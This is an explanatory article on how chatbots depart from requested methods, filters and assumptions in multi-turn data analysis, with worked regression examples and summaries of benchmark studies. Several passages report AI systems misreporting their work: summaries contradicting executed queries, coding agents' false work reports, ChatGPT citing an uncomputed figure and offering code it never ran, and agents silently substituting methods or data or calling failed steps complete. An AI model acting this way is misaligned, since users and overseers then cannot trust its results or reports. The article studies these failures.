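# How chatbots depart from requested methods, requirements and assumptions during multi-turn data analysis

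## What does it mean for a chatbot's data analysis to drift?

In conversational data analysis, a user types requests to a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which writes and runs code to analyse a dataset. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply, including any code it runs. Over many turns, the requests add up to a specification, which is everything the user has asked for that still applies: the data, filters, variables, method, definitions and output. Drift is a gap between that specification and the analysis the chatbot runs, which grows over several turns.

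OpenAI's help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT* warns that ChatGPT may choose a method or chart type that does not match the user's intent. It says users should review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result.

### How a chatbot analyses data

To work on a dataset, the language model inside a chatbot reads the conversation so far and writes code, usually in Python. A separate program, the code environment, runs this code on the uploaded file and returns a table, a chart, a number or an error message. The model then reads that output and either writes more code or describes the result to the user. *Data Analysis in the Era of Generative AI* (Inala, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls such an assistant a code interpreter and notes that a single request can take several passes, because the model splits the job into subtasks and writes code for each.

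The code environment keeps its contents between turns. ChatGPT's is a Jupyter notebook, which keeps the tables and variables from earlier code in memory, so a table that the chatbot filtered at turn 2 is still available at turn 3. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026), a benchmark of long analytical conversations, describes each turn formally. At turn t, the model receives the current request u(t), the history H of everything before it, and the environment E(t−1) left by the previous turn. It returns a response y(t) and leaves a new environment E(t). The right response depends on the request, the history and the environment, but no step compares the environment with the history.

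### Three places that can disagree

An analysis in progress exists in the conversation text, the variables in the code environment, and the prose summary that the user reads. The analytical state is the set of filters, definitions, assumptions and intermediate results in force at a given turn, and none of these places reliably holds all of it.

A conversation can refer to variables that no longer exist, for quite mundane reasons. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the environment in the version sold to developers expires after 20 minutes without use, and every Python object in it is lost. If the conversation still refers to a filtered table, the model has to rebuild it from the text. Inala and colleagues report that when a user goes back to an earlier message in ChatGPT, the system may similarly lose a data transformation it has already performed, and that a second attempt can give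 a different result because the model does not produce the same code every time.

The opposite failure occurs when a variable remains after the request behind it no longer applies. *StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who revises a cost figure halfway through an analysis. Results that the chatbot calculated from the old figure stay in memory with nothing to mark them as out of date, and code that uses them still runs.

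A chatbot's description of its analysis can also differ from the computation it ran. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes an analysis that was summarized as excluding trial accounts although its query had included them. In the paper's test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered 100 standalone database questions. When the model wrote a short plain-language summary of the intended operations before writing the query, 83% of the queries ran, but the final answer followed from both the query and the summary in only 67% of cases. Without the summary, both figures were 84%, so the extra disagreement arose when there was a written description to contradict. An inspection of failed runs in *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, also found reported results with no basis in the code that ran.

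The largest count comes from software development. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents had written during real software projects and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate case from the paper, an agent created four new task files and reported that the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14, when the folder held 10. The rate may not carry over to data analysis, but in both fields a model acts through code and then describes its own actions. In a conversation, that description matters to the user and also to the model, which reads its earlier summaries as part of the history at the next turn.

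### Regression and aggregation: a worked example

Much of what follows depends on the difference between two ways of answering a question with data. Suppose a hospital phones some patients after they go home and wants to know whether the call prevents readmission. In the invented figures below, staff mostly phoned severely ill patients.

| Patients | Phoned: readmitted | Not phoned: readmitted |
|---|---|---|
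| Severe illness | 160 of 400 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Mild illness | 10 of 100 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All patients | 170 of 500 (34%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |

Aggregation means summarising data by group with counts, averages or percentages, without adjusting for other variables. The bottom row is an aggregation, and it makes the call look harmful because 34% of the phoned patients came back, compared with 28% of the others. But the two rows above it show that phoned patients came back less often among both the severely ill and the mildly ill. The phoned group does worse overall only because it contains far more severely ill people.

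Logistic regression is a model of a yes/no outcome that estimates each variable's effect with the others held fixed. A variable that goes into the model so that its influence is adjusted for is a covariate; here the covariate is severity. If p is the probability of readmission, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × phoned + b₂ × severe,

where "phoned" and "severe" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds: a 20% chance of readmission is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. For mild patients the odds are 0.11 with a call and 0.25 without, a ratio of 0.44. For severe patients they are 0.67 and 1.5, again 0.44. The regression recovers this figure from b₁ (it is e raised to the power b₁), and the reading is that a call goes with less than half the odds of readmission for patients of equal severity. An odds ratio below 1 means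 lower odds and one above 1 means higher odds. It is not a ratio of probabilities, which for the severe patients would be 40/60, or 0.67.

The odds ratio calculated from the bottom row alone is 1.32. Both numbers are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. A hospital that requested the regression and received the percentages might well cancel the calls.

### Four kinds of departure

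Suppose the user asks for this regression on adult patients only, with readmission defined as a return within 30 days. The chatbot can depart from this specification in four ways.

- Method substitution is running a different statistical method from the one requested. The chatbot returns a table of readmission percentages in place of the regression.
- A dropped constraint is a requirement that every later result must respect and that the chatbot stops applying. Children, whom the user excluded at turn 2, are back in the counts at turn 9.
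- A changed assumption is a definition or choice that shifts underneath the results. "Readmission" meant a return within 30 days and now means a return at any time.
- Unsolicited analysis is a test, chart, model or data change that the user did not request. The chatbot adds a comparison of men and women.

The kinds of drift overlap. A chatbot that replaces the regression with percentages also drops the adjustment for severity. Dutta and Moharir give an example of a business question that a single query can depart from in several ways. An analyst wants to know which region earned the most per active customer, on average, in the previous quarter, excluding trial accounts. The code can use total revenue instead of average revenue, include the trial accounts, and use the calendar quarter when the company means its fiscal quarter, and still return the name of a region.

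When the user has left a choice open, a chatbot that picks a reasonable option has not departed from the request. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents independently tested the same hypothesis on the same dataset but differed in how many covariates they used, which regression they ran and how they calculated uncertainty. Many of these versions were defensible. *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about low-budget horror films that doesn't define "low-budget". The correlation between budget and rating depends on the cutoff. A chatbot that sets the cutoff at $1 million is filling a gap, but if it uses $1 million at turn 3 and $5 million at turn 8, it has changed an assumption. If the user changes the definition, the specification changes too, and the chatbot would then depart from it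 by continuing to use the old definition.

A one-off coding error becomes drift when the chatbot builds on it in later turns. If the chatbot joins two tables incorrectly, the result is wrong, but the damage may end there if it writes fresh code from the original file at the next turn. If it saves the faulty table and keeps using it, the error carries into later results, which can move further from what the user requested. Because drift takes several turns to appear, a test made of single requests can count departures but cannot show drift.

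### Silent and disclosed departures

A departure is disclosed when the chatbot tells the user in its reply, in words the user can act on, that the analysis differs from the request. Otherwise the departure is silent. A general warning on a help page does not disclose a particular substitution, and code on the screen does not disclose it to a user who cannot read code.

Silent error is a narrower term for a wrong result that comes from code that ran normally and is delivered with no sign of failure. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, over 1,054 single tasks from three benchmarks. The agent scored zero on 580 of them. In 405 of those failures (69.8%, or 38% of all tasks), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no problem. One task was to set two top-five rankings side by side. A baseline agent joined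 them without specifying which rows matched, so it paired every row in one ranking with every row in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows.

How often this happens depends a lot on the model. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested openly downloadable models on preparing longitudinal data. The weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, wrote scripts that ran without warnings and produced well-formed variables. Its errors showed up only in a cell-by-cell comparison with the reference data. The regressions that the researchers re-ran on data from the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave exactly the reference coefficients.

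A silent departure may contain no error. The hospital's 34% and 28% are correct percentages from bug-free code, so a check that looks only for bugs would pass them.

### When a departure is legitimate

Sometimes the requested method does not suit the data. If none of the phoned patients had been readmitted, the odds of readmission in that group would be zero, and ordinary logistic regression would have no finite estimate for the effect of the call. Software may print an implausibly large number or a warning. If the outcome column held the number of readmissions instead of a yes or no, the user would probably want a different model. In either case, a chatbot would serve the user poorly if it ran the requested regression and reported the output without comment.

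If a requested method does not fit, the chatbot should explain why, propose an alternative and let the user decide. Once the user agrees, the alternative becomes part of the specification. It is best to ask first, but Dutta, Gupta and colleagues also allow for an assistant that answers at once and states its assumptions alongside. The user can then reverse the choice, provided the statement is specific enough to notice. The reason for the change must lie in the data or the question, so a chatbot should not replace a regression with percentages just because they are quicker to produce.

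AI companies have published norms that come close to this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and is used in their training. According to one passage, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where its help falls short, and should not pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, quotes this passage with approval. The passage covers deliberate substitutions better than unintended ones, because a chatbot that loses a filter at turn 9 has not necessarily held anything back on purpose.

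### What kinds of evidence exist

Researchers have studied these departures by watching people work, by simulating conversations and by scoring answers against a reference. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT and a plugin that ran its code. Of the 301 prompts, 36 corrected an assumption the chatbot had made. Watching people work shows what real users notice and how they try to repair it, but it cannot count the assumptions that nobody noticed. The participants were also a small and unusual group, all experienced analysts from one research institute.

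In simulated conversations, a second language model plays the user. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues built 1,420 problems from published analyses and gave their simulated user the code behind each expected answer, so that it could reply consistently when the assistant under test asked, say, what "low-budget" meant. The simulated user offers no information unless asked and does not object to a wrong method, and the conversation ends when the assistant gives its answer. The design tests whether an assistant asks before it assumes, but not whether a person would have caught the mistake.

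Benchmarks with reference answers can catch silent errors, but most score only the final answer, so they miss wrong computations that happen to produce the right answer. Dutta and Moharir checked for these by comparing each query with a reference query. Across three ways of prompting Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 100 questions, the model gave 66 correct answers, 35 of which came from a computation that failed the check. The checker rejects some valid queries that are written differently from the reference, so the true number of wrong computations is probably lower.

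## What happens when a chatbot replaces the statistical method it was asked for?

A chatbot that substitutes a method can still appear to answer the question. If a manager asks whether a discount keeps customers, the chatbot can write a sentence about discounts and cancellations using either group percentages or a logistic regression. The reader needs to know which calculation the chatbot ran to tell the two answers apart.

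### A constructed example: do discounts keep customers?

The company and figures in this example are invented. A subscription business gave some customers a discount and wants to know whether the discount stops them leaving. An analyst uploads the customer file to a chatbot and asks for a logistic regression of leaving on the discount, adjusted for tenure (whether a customer is new or long-standing).

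| Customers | With discount: left | Without discount: left |
|---|---|---|
| New | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Long-standing | 20 of 200 (10%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| All customers | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 200 of 900 (22%) |

The chatbot groups the customers by discount and reports the bottom row instead of fitting the model. The odds of leaving are 340/660 = 0.515 with a discount and 200/700 = 0.286 without, which gives an odds ratio of 1.80, so the discount looks harmful.

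The two percentages average over different mixes of customers. New customers leave far more often than long-standing ones, and they make up 80% of the discounted group but only 22% of the other group:

with discount: 0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 10% = 34%

without discount: 0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 14.3% = 22%

As in the hospital example, the bottom row reverses the pattern within the groups.

The regression that the analyst requested keeps the tenure groups apart:

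log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × discount + b₂ × new

The model has the same form as the hospital's, but p is now the probability of leaving. The figures are simple enough to calculate the coefficients by hand from the odds in each cell.

1. Long-standing customers without a discount have odds of 100/600 = 0.167, so b₀ = log 0.167 = −1.79.
2. Long-standing customers with a discount have odds of 20/180 = 0.111. That is 0.667 times the previous figure, so b₁ = log 0.667 = −0.405.
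3. New customers without a discount have odds of 100/100 = 1, six times those in step 1, so b₂ = log 6 = 1.79.
4. For new customers with a discount, the model predicts odds of 0.167 × 0.667 × 6 = 0.667. The data give 320/480, which is the same.

The adjusted odds ratio for the discount is therefore 0.67. Among customers of the same tenure, a discount goes with odds of leaving that are a third lower, so it looks protective. (It may still not be the cause, since the model adjusts for tenure and nothing else.)

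A significance test would not reveal that the chatbot had switched methods. The odds ratio's 95% confidence interval, a conventional range of uncertainty around an estimate, is 1.47 to 2.21 using the group averages and 0.51 to 0.87 using the regression. Neither interval includes 1, so each analysis looks conclusive by itself, and a larger customer file would only make both look more certain.

### Recorded cases

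There are few published first-hand records of chatbots replacing a requested method. None of those below matches the example exactly, in which a user requests a logistic regression and receives group averages. The most detailed records come from automated single tasks, where no user was present to object.

The closest example is in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, by Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026). They took 48 published social science papers and gave AI agents the data and a written description of each paper's methods, but not the results or the original code. Each agent had to write Python code that filled in blank copies of the paper's tables. One of the papers, an experiment on voting, originally used a mediation analysis that adjusted for covariates. Mediation analysis splits a treatment's effect into the part that works through an intermediate variable and the part that does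 not.

None of the seven combinations of model and agent software ran that analysis. Claude Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's Claude Code, took simple differences between average effects. GPT-5.4, in the open-source program OpenCode, compared the averages of the treatment and control groups round by round. The same model in another program, mini-SWE-agent, filled every effect cell with a plain difference in means, calculated on hand-picked subsets of the data. Other combinations ran ordinary regressions. Several of these substitutions replaced an adjusted model with an unadjusted comparison, as in the discount example. The numbers went into a table that still had the original row and column labels.

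The number of agents that disobeyed is less clear. Only the Claude Code substitution contradicted the description that the agent had received. GPT-5.4, a language model, attributed the others to agents filling a gap because the published paper had not fully described its own code. When people checked 49 of the model's judgments about where an error had started, they confirmed 33. They agreed with its account of the kind of difference in 47 of the 49 cases. We can therefore be fairly confident that the agents ran something other than the requested method, but less confident about whose fault it was.

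The voting experiment also provides little evidence of how common such substitutions are, because Kohler and colleagues present it as a sample of their error records and do not count substitutions separately. Overall, the agents did rather well. Depending on the combination, 75% to 91% of their coefficients had the same sign as the published ones.

*DARE* (2026) includes two more cases, from a test of ten models on 100 tasks in R, a programming language for statistics. One task was to calculate "regulatory scores", which estimate how strongly each stretch of DNA affects gene activity. A specialised R function does this, but an agent without documentation for it instead divided one count by another in each row and took the logarithm. The code ran normally and gave −0.348, when the correct score was −0.219. The request had named the scores but not the function. The reply mentioned a log ratio,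 so a geneticist might have caught the change, but anyone else would have assumed that this was how regulatory scores are calculated.

In the other case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to use a particular procedure for a mixed model, a regression for data that come in groups. It fitted the model with a different, widely used R package and improvised the uncertainty calculation. Its interval for one variance ran from −137 to 435, compared with −34 to 170 from the requested procedure.

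In an undated account published by the University of Geneva, a user asked ChatGPT for R code for "agglomerative neighbor scaling", a method that does not exist. ChatGPT described the method as less popular in R packages and explained a similar one instead.

Benchmarks give some idea of how common the problem is, but their categories don't isolate substitution. *DARE* sorted the 682 wrong answers from its 1,000 runs without documentation and put only 5 under "wrong method, target, or extraction". Another 358 were wrong numerical or statistical results. Because *DARE* sorted answers by what was wrong with the final answer, a substitution that produced a wrong number could easily have been counted among the 358. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) instead looked for the first mistake in each incorrect response. Its "function errors", which cover both incorrect and incorrectly applied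 analytical methods, reached a normalised rate of 37.7% in predictive tasks, 23.0% in inferential tasks and 13.4% in descriptive ones. Trouble with methods was evidently still common in 2026, but these figures combine cases where a model ignored a named method with cases where it was free to choose and chose badly.

### What users saw

The studies of people at work are older, and newer models have long since succeeded the ones they used. These studies are more useful for understanding how a missing method looks to a user than for estimating how often current chatbots leave one out.

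Chopra, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Using Conversational AI for Data Science*, observed 14 professional data scientists using ChatGPT. The sessions used the March 2023 versions, which ran on GPT-3.5, and participants copied the code into their own notebooks. One task was to identify which columns in a file of New York ambulance calls were useful for prediction. Participants often expected code that would measure this, for example by training a model and reading the weight it gave each column. ChatGPT frequently returned a general explanation of why column selection matters, with three or four ways to do it. It rarely wrote code until the participant explicitly asked for it. Participants used 47 of the study's 111 prompts on this task.

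These replies are a borderline case of substitution, because many of the prompts had not specified a method or even asked for code. ChatGPT made a clearer omission when one participant asked for a model to predict response times. Its code skipped standardisation, which puts columns on a common scale, and the participant noticed only because they knew the code should include it. ChatGPT also guessed the type of each column from its name, and for two participants the resulting code crashed while training a model. All 14 participants had to correct some assumption of this kind. In a follow-up survey, 92% of the 98 respondents who had used such tools for data science expected to go back and forth with ChatGPT to refine a prompt.

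By the time of the 15-person study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, ChatGPT could run code through a plugin. Four participants had to train an explainable model that predicts heart disease and report the main contributing factors, a task close to the discount example. The study did not count method substitutions, but participants did use prompts to repair methods. Of the 301 prompts, 106 steered how the chatbot did the work, and 20 of those explicitly added, removed or changed code from earlier steps. One participant had to tell ChatGPT to assign each row to several classes, not only to the closest one. In another 21 prompts, participants asked for explanations, including which algorithm the chatbot had used.

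Those participants could all read code, but they still struggled. Conversations averaged 20 chatbot messages, and a typical response had 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation. People lost track of what the chatbot had assumed and asked for an undo button. One told the chatbot to ignore its earlier data cleaning and start from scratch. Because of these difficulties, the researchers built and compared other interfaces.

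*Investigating Interaction Modes and User Agency in Human-LLM Collaboration* (Guo, Mohanty and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with nine data scientists at a multinational company who had tried two prototypes built on GPT-4. One was an ordinary chat window, and the other drafted a step-by-step plan, then wrote and ran the code. The tasks involved questions about factory data, such as whether one production station contributes to faults at the next. Sometimes the language model suggested a complex method such as machine learning but did not carry it out. One participant was "very unsatisfied" to receive neither a model nor an explanation.

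The tool, rather than the participant, had first proposed that model. But a user who accepts a plan that includes a model can reasonably expect the tool to fit it, so the model becomes part of the specification. The prototype that ran its own code also handled most errors itself, often out of the user's sight, so a user would have had little way of knowing whether a model had failed or the tool had never tried to fit one.

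*I tested AI tools on data analysis*, published on the Online Journalism Blog, describes a more recent test of four chatbots that could run code. In 2025, Paul Bradshaw, who teaches data journalism and was the only user in the test, questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot about a file of companies' gender pay gaps. He asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for a multiple regression, which estimates the effects of several variables together. After answering an earlier question about the correlation between two variables, ChatGPT built a narrower regression than he had requested, using variables similar to those two and leaving out others.

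Bradshaw also recorded ChatGPT skipping the calculation altogether. When asked what proportion of companies had a pay gap favouring women, it answered incorrectly that 2,361 of 14,036 did, or 16.8%. It had not run any code, but it ended the reply by offering to show "the exact code used".

### Possible triggers

None of these records is enough on its own to explain why a chatbot abandons a method. Several triggers are plausible, with stronger evidence for some than for others.

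The best-supported reason for replacing a requested method is that a tool does not work. In *Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark of building-engineering tasks, one task required EnergyPlus, a program that simulates a building's energy use. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models replaced the simulation with surrogate models, which are simpler approximations of it. Eight runs with a fully specified request delivered surrogate results and a placeholder for one of the required files. The output had the right format and looked valid. Claude agents searched the machine, found an installed copy of EnergyPlus and scored 100 on every run with a fully specified request. The setup was faulty, and the researchers intend to repeat the affected runs, but the fault makes the case informative because both groups of agents met the same obstacle and only one changed the method.

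*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a similar reaction in a database task. Llama 4 Maverick searched for a company, correctly found that it was not in the data, and switched to one with a similar name without being told to. In this case the model replaced the data rather than the method. The statistical equivalent would be a chatbot that produces a table of averages after its regression code crashes, but this is conjecture because none of these studies recorded such a case.

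Experimental evidence suggests that chatbots replace some methods because they are unfamiliar with the requested procedure. *DARE* ran the same ten language models with and without a search tool that finds documentation for suitable R functions. With the tool, average accuracy rose from 31.8% to 62.2%, and both substitutions described above disappeared. In one task, however, all ten received the right page and still reported figures from a differently configured statistical model. Unfamiliarity is also a poor explanation for a missing logistic regression, which is among the most common methods in statistics. It fits the voting experiment better, because the original mediation routine was written for R and the agents had to work in Python, but Kohler and colleagues did not test that explanation.

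A model's failure to converge is another possible reason for a chatbot to replace it with averages. Software fits a logistic regression by starting from a guess and improving the coefficients step by step until they barely change. With some datasets they never settle, and the software issues a warning. Averages can't fail in this way, so they are an obvious fallback. *ReasModel* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents for mathematical modelling in which such warnings changed an analysis. After convergence warnings on a first fit, one agent logged the problem cases, a coordinating agent paused the later steps, and a third added fallbacks for the original mixed model. One fallback left out anomalous samples, and another calculated standard errors that allow for repeated measurements of the same person. The system disclosed the change in its write-up, and both the original method and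 the fallbacks were fairly sophisticated. The example is therefore evidence that non-convergence can prompt a change of plan, but it is still conjecture that a chatbot would switch to averages without saying so.

Substitution is sometimes a design choice. The test suite for *DSFlow* (2026), a data-analysis agent with built-in statistical checks, includes a request for an unsupported method, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees to make predictions. The agent is expected to switch to a valid method or a fallback, and explicitly not to ask the user. It is expected to ask when it is unclear which column the user wants to predict. The design evidently lets the software choose the method but leaves the choice of column to the user.

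Limited evidence suggests that an informal word can leave the choice of statistic to the chatbot, and that previous turns can influence that choice. When Bradshaw asked for the "typical" pay gap, ChatGPT took the median of the companies' mean gaps and Gemini took the median of their median gaps. Gemini chose a median partly because it had reported a mean earlier in the conversation.

An informal question might also displace a regression, but this is conjecture. Suppose the analyst in the discount example does get the regression at turn 1 and asks at turn 5, "So are people with a discount more likely to leave?" The answer is yes if the question is taken literally (34% of people with a discount leave, against 22% of those without), but no if the adjustment for tenure still applies. Because the literal reading is plausible, a test of whether informal questions displace regressions would first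 have to establish which reading the user meant.

Chatbots may also settle for a simpler method to save effort. Kohler and colleagues found that the most accurate combination of model and program, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, made more than twice as many tool calls as the others. The same model in mini-SWE-agent was the least accurate of the seven combinations at matching the sign of published coefficients. This is only a correlation, and the two programs differ in other ways. Lack of time is probably not the main problem, at least in software development. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tested coding agents on long projects, attributes few failures to the time limit. In 26% of failed steps, the agent named specific failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. In another 52%, it reported the step as complete without mentioning any shortcoming. Neither study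 shows an agent choosing a statistical method because it was easier.

### When a simpler summary is enough

Substitution can reasonably be defended because a user who can't fit a regression may find a percentage they can verify more useful than an odds ratio they have to trust. Anyone with a spreadsheet can confirm that 340 of 1,000 discounted customers left, but checking a regression coefficient means fitting the model again. One participant interviewed by Guo and colleagues liked how quickly the answer arrived but did not know how to trust it without redoing the work.

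Different methods also often lead to the same conclusion. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), language models reanalysed data from published studies and reached the original qualitative conclusion in 80% of cases, often without recovering the exact effect size. Someone who only needs the direction of an effect can tolerate some variation in method. But this result is weaker evidence that replacing a method is harmless than it looks. The effect sizes may differ because a short hypothesis often leaves the choice of statistical model and control variables open, or because the language models made errors. The overall rate of agreement also does not show how often a conclusion stays the same when an unadjusted comparison replaces an adjusted model, a substitution that changes the direction of the effect in the discount example.

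The defence holds when the question is only descriptive. If the company wants to know what share of its discounted customers it lost, the answer is 34%, and a regression would add nothing.

Plain percentages would also have shown the right direction of effect if the company had handed out discounts by lottery, because both groups would have had roughly the same mix of tenure. With the overall mix of 1,000 new and 900 long-standing customers, about 26% of the discounted group would have left, compared with 33% of the rest. However, the odds ratio from those percentages would be 0.70 rather than the adjusted 0.67, because odds ratios do not average across tenure groups as percentages do. A user who has to report the adjusted figure still needs the regression.

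Without a lottery, a table can adjust for one or two covariates if every cell has enough people. The top two rows of the discount table are also aggregates, and they show that customers with a discount left less often in both tenure groups. The chatbot's mistake was to leave tenure out of the grouping. Tables quickly stop working as covariates are added. Five covariates with four values each make 1,024 combinations, or 2,048 cells when each is split by discount, which is more cells than the company has customers. A regression can still adjust for that many covariates by assuming that their effects combine in a regular way across the cells, but that assumption needs checking too.

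The requested method is sometimes not the best one. In a *Buildrix* task on modelling a heat pump, 15 of the 18 runs that received an engineer's workflow followed it step by step and matched the engineer's score of 94.4. Eleven other runs examined the model's errors at each outdoor temperature, found a cold-weather operating mode that the engineer's method had missed, and scored between 99.5 and 100. An engineer who receives the better model still needs to know that the method changed, if only to avoid describing the old one in the report.

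## How do variables, filters and other requirements drop out?

A chatbot can run the method the user requested and still answer a different question, because it uses the wrong rows or leaves out a variable. A filter or covariate is often only one line of code or one word in a formula. All later code has to inherit or repeat it, and ordinary programming can lose it in several ways.

### One filter, from turn 2 to turn 9

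Suppose the 1,000 patients in the hospital example are all adults, and the file also includes 200 children, 10 of whom returned within 30 days. At turn 2, the user restricts the analysis to adults. The chatbot works in Python, and its table is named `df`.

| Turn | Code | Rows in `df` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `df = pd.read_csv("patients.csv")` | 1,200 |
| 2 | `df = df[df["age"] >= 18]` | 1,000 |
| 3 to 8 | Tables and regressions that use `df` | 1,000 |
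| 9 | `df = pd.read_csv("patients.csv")`, then `df["readmitted"].mean()` | 1,200 |

At turn 9 the user asks for the overall readmission rate, and the chatbot writes a script that, like most scripts, starts by loading the file. The age filter was stated in turn 2 and applied to the table in memory, but it was never saved to the file, so loading the file replaces the filtered table with unfiltered data. The code runs without a warning and returns a rate of 320/1,200, or 26.7%, instead of the adult rate of 310/1,000, or 31%.

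How far the error spreads depends on how the tables are named. Because the script reused `df`, code at turn 10 that builds on the saved table will include the children too. If the chatbot had saved the adults under a separate name, such as `adults`, that table would have survived the reload. But memory would then hold two tables, and each new piece of code would have to use the right one. If the chatbot added a length-of-stay column to `df` at turn 6, only `df` would have the data needed for a question about length of stay at turn 9, and using it would bring the children back without a reload.

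### Code written from scratch

Some models write their code from scratch at each call instead of reusing saved variables. In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025) planted errors in three public datasets and gave them to four language models to clean. Each model could run Python in a session that kept its variables, and could submit a cleaned file to see how well a fixed prediction model performed after training on it. No user took part. The researchers noticed in the logs that o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did this and seemed to ignore the saved session. Only GPT-4o built on its earlier results.

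This observation comes from reading logs, not from a count, and newer models have since replaced all four. The study also did not trace any lost filter to the habit. The opening prompt set a standing rule against new columns, and the study recorded how often the models broke it. Extra columns appeared in 8.8% of submissions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.9% from GPT-4o, 5.1% from Gemini and none from o3-mini. The one model that used its saved work was therefore among those that broke the rule, while o3-mini followed it despite starting afresh. The scoring tool rejected files with extra columns, but an ordinary code environment will not reject a readmission rate that wrongly includes children.

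A script that loads the raw file and reapplies every filter is easier to check than one that depends on state left over from eight earlier turns. But the model has to reconstruct those filters from the conversation, and it may miss some.

Xu and colleagues tested that reconstruction with GPT-5.4. They cleared the code environment once during each long analysis, at turn 2, 4, 6 or 15, and left the text of the conversation in place. Clearing substantially reduced accuracy in analyses where the model had answered at least 70% of the later turns correctly without it. In the other analyses, clearing helped slightly, presumably by removing faulty tables. Some of this pattern may be chance, because the researchers grouped the analyses by their original scores and then compared those same scores with the scores after clearing. Unusually high or low scores tend to move towards the average when a test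 is repeated.

### Covariates lost in a refit

A regression formula lists every variable in the model. The hospital's would be `readmitted ~ phoned + severe`. If the user later asks to add the patient's sex, the chatbot should write `readmitted ~ phoned + severe + sex`, but `readmitted ~ phoned + sex` also runs without an error because the software does not compare each formula with the last one. If sex is unrelated to severity, phone calls or readmission, dropping severity moves the odds ratio for the call from 0.44 back to about 1.32, much as dropping tenure moves the discount's odds ratio from 0.67 to 1.80.

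A refit changes one part of a specification and keeps the rest, which seems to be harder for models than starting something new. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that receive instructions over several turns, found that models had notably more difficulty following an update to an existing constraint than a new one. In data analysis, the five models that Xu and colleagues tested averaged 44.4% accuracy on turns that set up something new and 32.2% on turns that revised an existing filter, formula or definition. Revisions tend to come later in a conversation, when accuracy is lower anyway, so the gap probably overstates the difficulty of revising. Neither benchmark counts lost covariates separately.

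### Cases lost in joins and clean-up

A join can change the sample even if nobody removes a filter. In pandas, the Python library in the example, the standard join keeps only rows that have a match in both tables. If the hospital joins its patients to a list of family doctors, patients without a registered doctor are dropped. A join can also multiply rows, as in the 25-row table of rankings described earlier.

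By default, the command `dropna()` deletes every row that has a gap in any column, including columns the analysis never uses. If each of 20 columns is blank for a random 2% of patients, only about 67% of patients remain (0.98²⁰). Real gaps are rarely random. If they occur mostly in the records of severely ill patients, the remaining sample will also be less severely ill than the original. Many regression routines also skip rows with a gap in any of the model's variables, so adding a covariate can shrink the sample even when the formula is right.

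*AgentGym2* (2026), a benchmark of agents in deliberately untidy settings, describes a data-analysis task whose cleaning rules were in an accompanying README file. The model explored too little of the dataset, misread the task and removed all the null data. Misread instructions were the most common type of failure in the benchmark's data-analysis tasks, at 27.0%.

Filling in missing values can also hide a problem. In one of their datasets, Bendinelli and colleagues blanked out the country in 70% of the Portuguese hotel bookings from 2016 and 2017. The models generally kept those rows and labelled the country "Other", though GPT-4o handled the gaps correctly in one run. A later filter for Portuguese guests would miss the relabelled bookings, and an analyst could no longer find out why by counting missing values.

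### Restrictions that last for one turn

Some requests change the rest of the analysis, while others are hypothetical and apply to only one turn. Xu and colleagues give the example of a cutoff for highly active users. A request to use 20 sessions as the new cutoff in the following analysis is a lasting update, but a request to recompute the result assuming a 5-session cutoff applies only to that turn.

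In code, whether a filter carries over to later turns depends on whether the chatbot saves the filtered table. The line `df[df["age"] >= 18]["readmitted"].mean()` gives the correct adult rate at turn 2 but leaves all 1,200 patients in `df`. The user sees a correct answer and has good reason to think the restriction is still in place, but calculations on `df` at turn 3 include every patient. The reverse mistake is to save a what-if filter, which makes a temporary restriction permanent.

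Models handled temporary updates a little worse than lasting ones, averaging 28.5% accuracy on the temporary ones. The test was strict because the researchers deliberately removed reminders of earlier filters from many requests. Real users also leave out these reminders, since repeating "adults only" at every turn would be tedious.

### Models that can repeat a requirement and still break it

Models can often still recite the requirements they break, so forgetting doesn't explain all of these failures. Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex to sort 3,207 incorrect turns by cause. The most common problem was that the model worked correctly from an earlier wrong result. Applying the wrong version of a filter or definition was also more common than failing to recall or use earlier information. Human annotators who relabelled 200 of the cases agreed with Codex on 81.5%.

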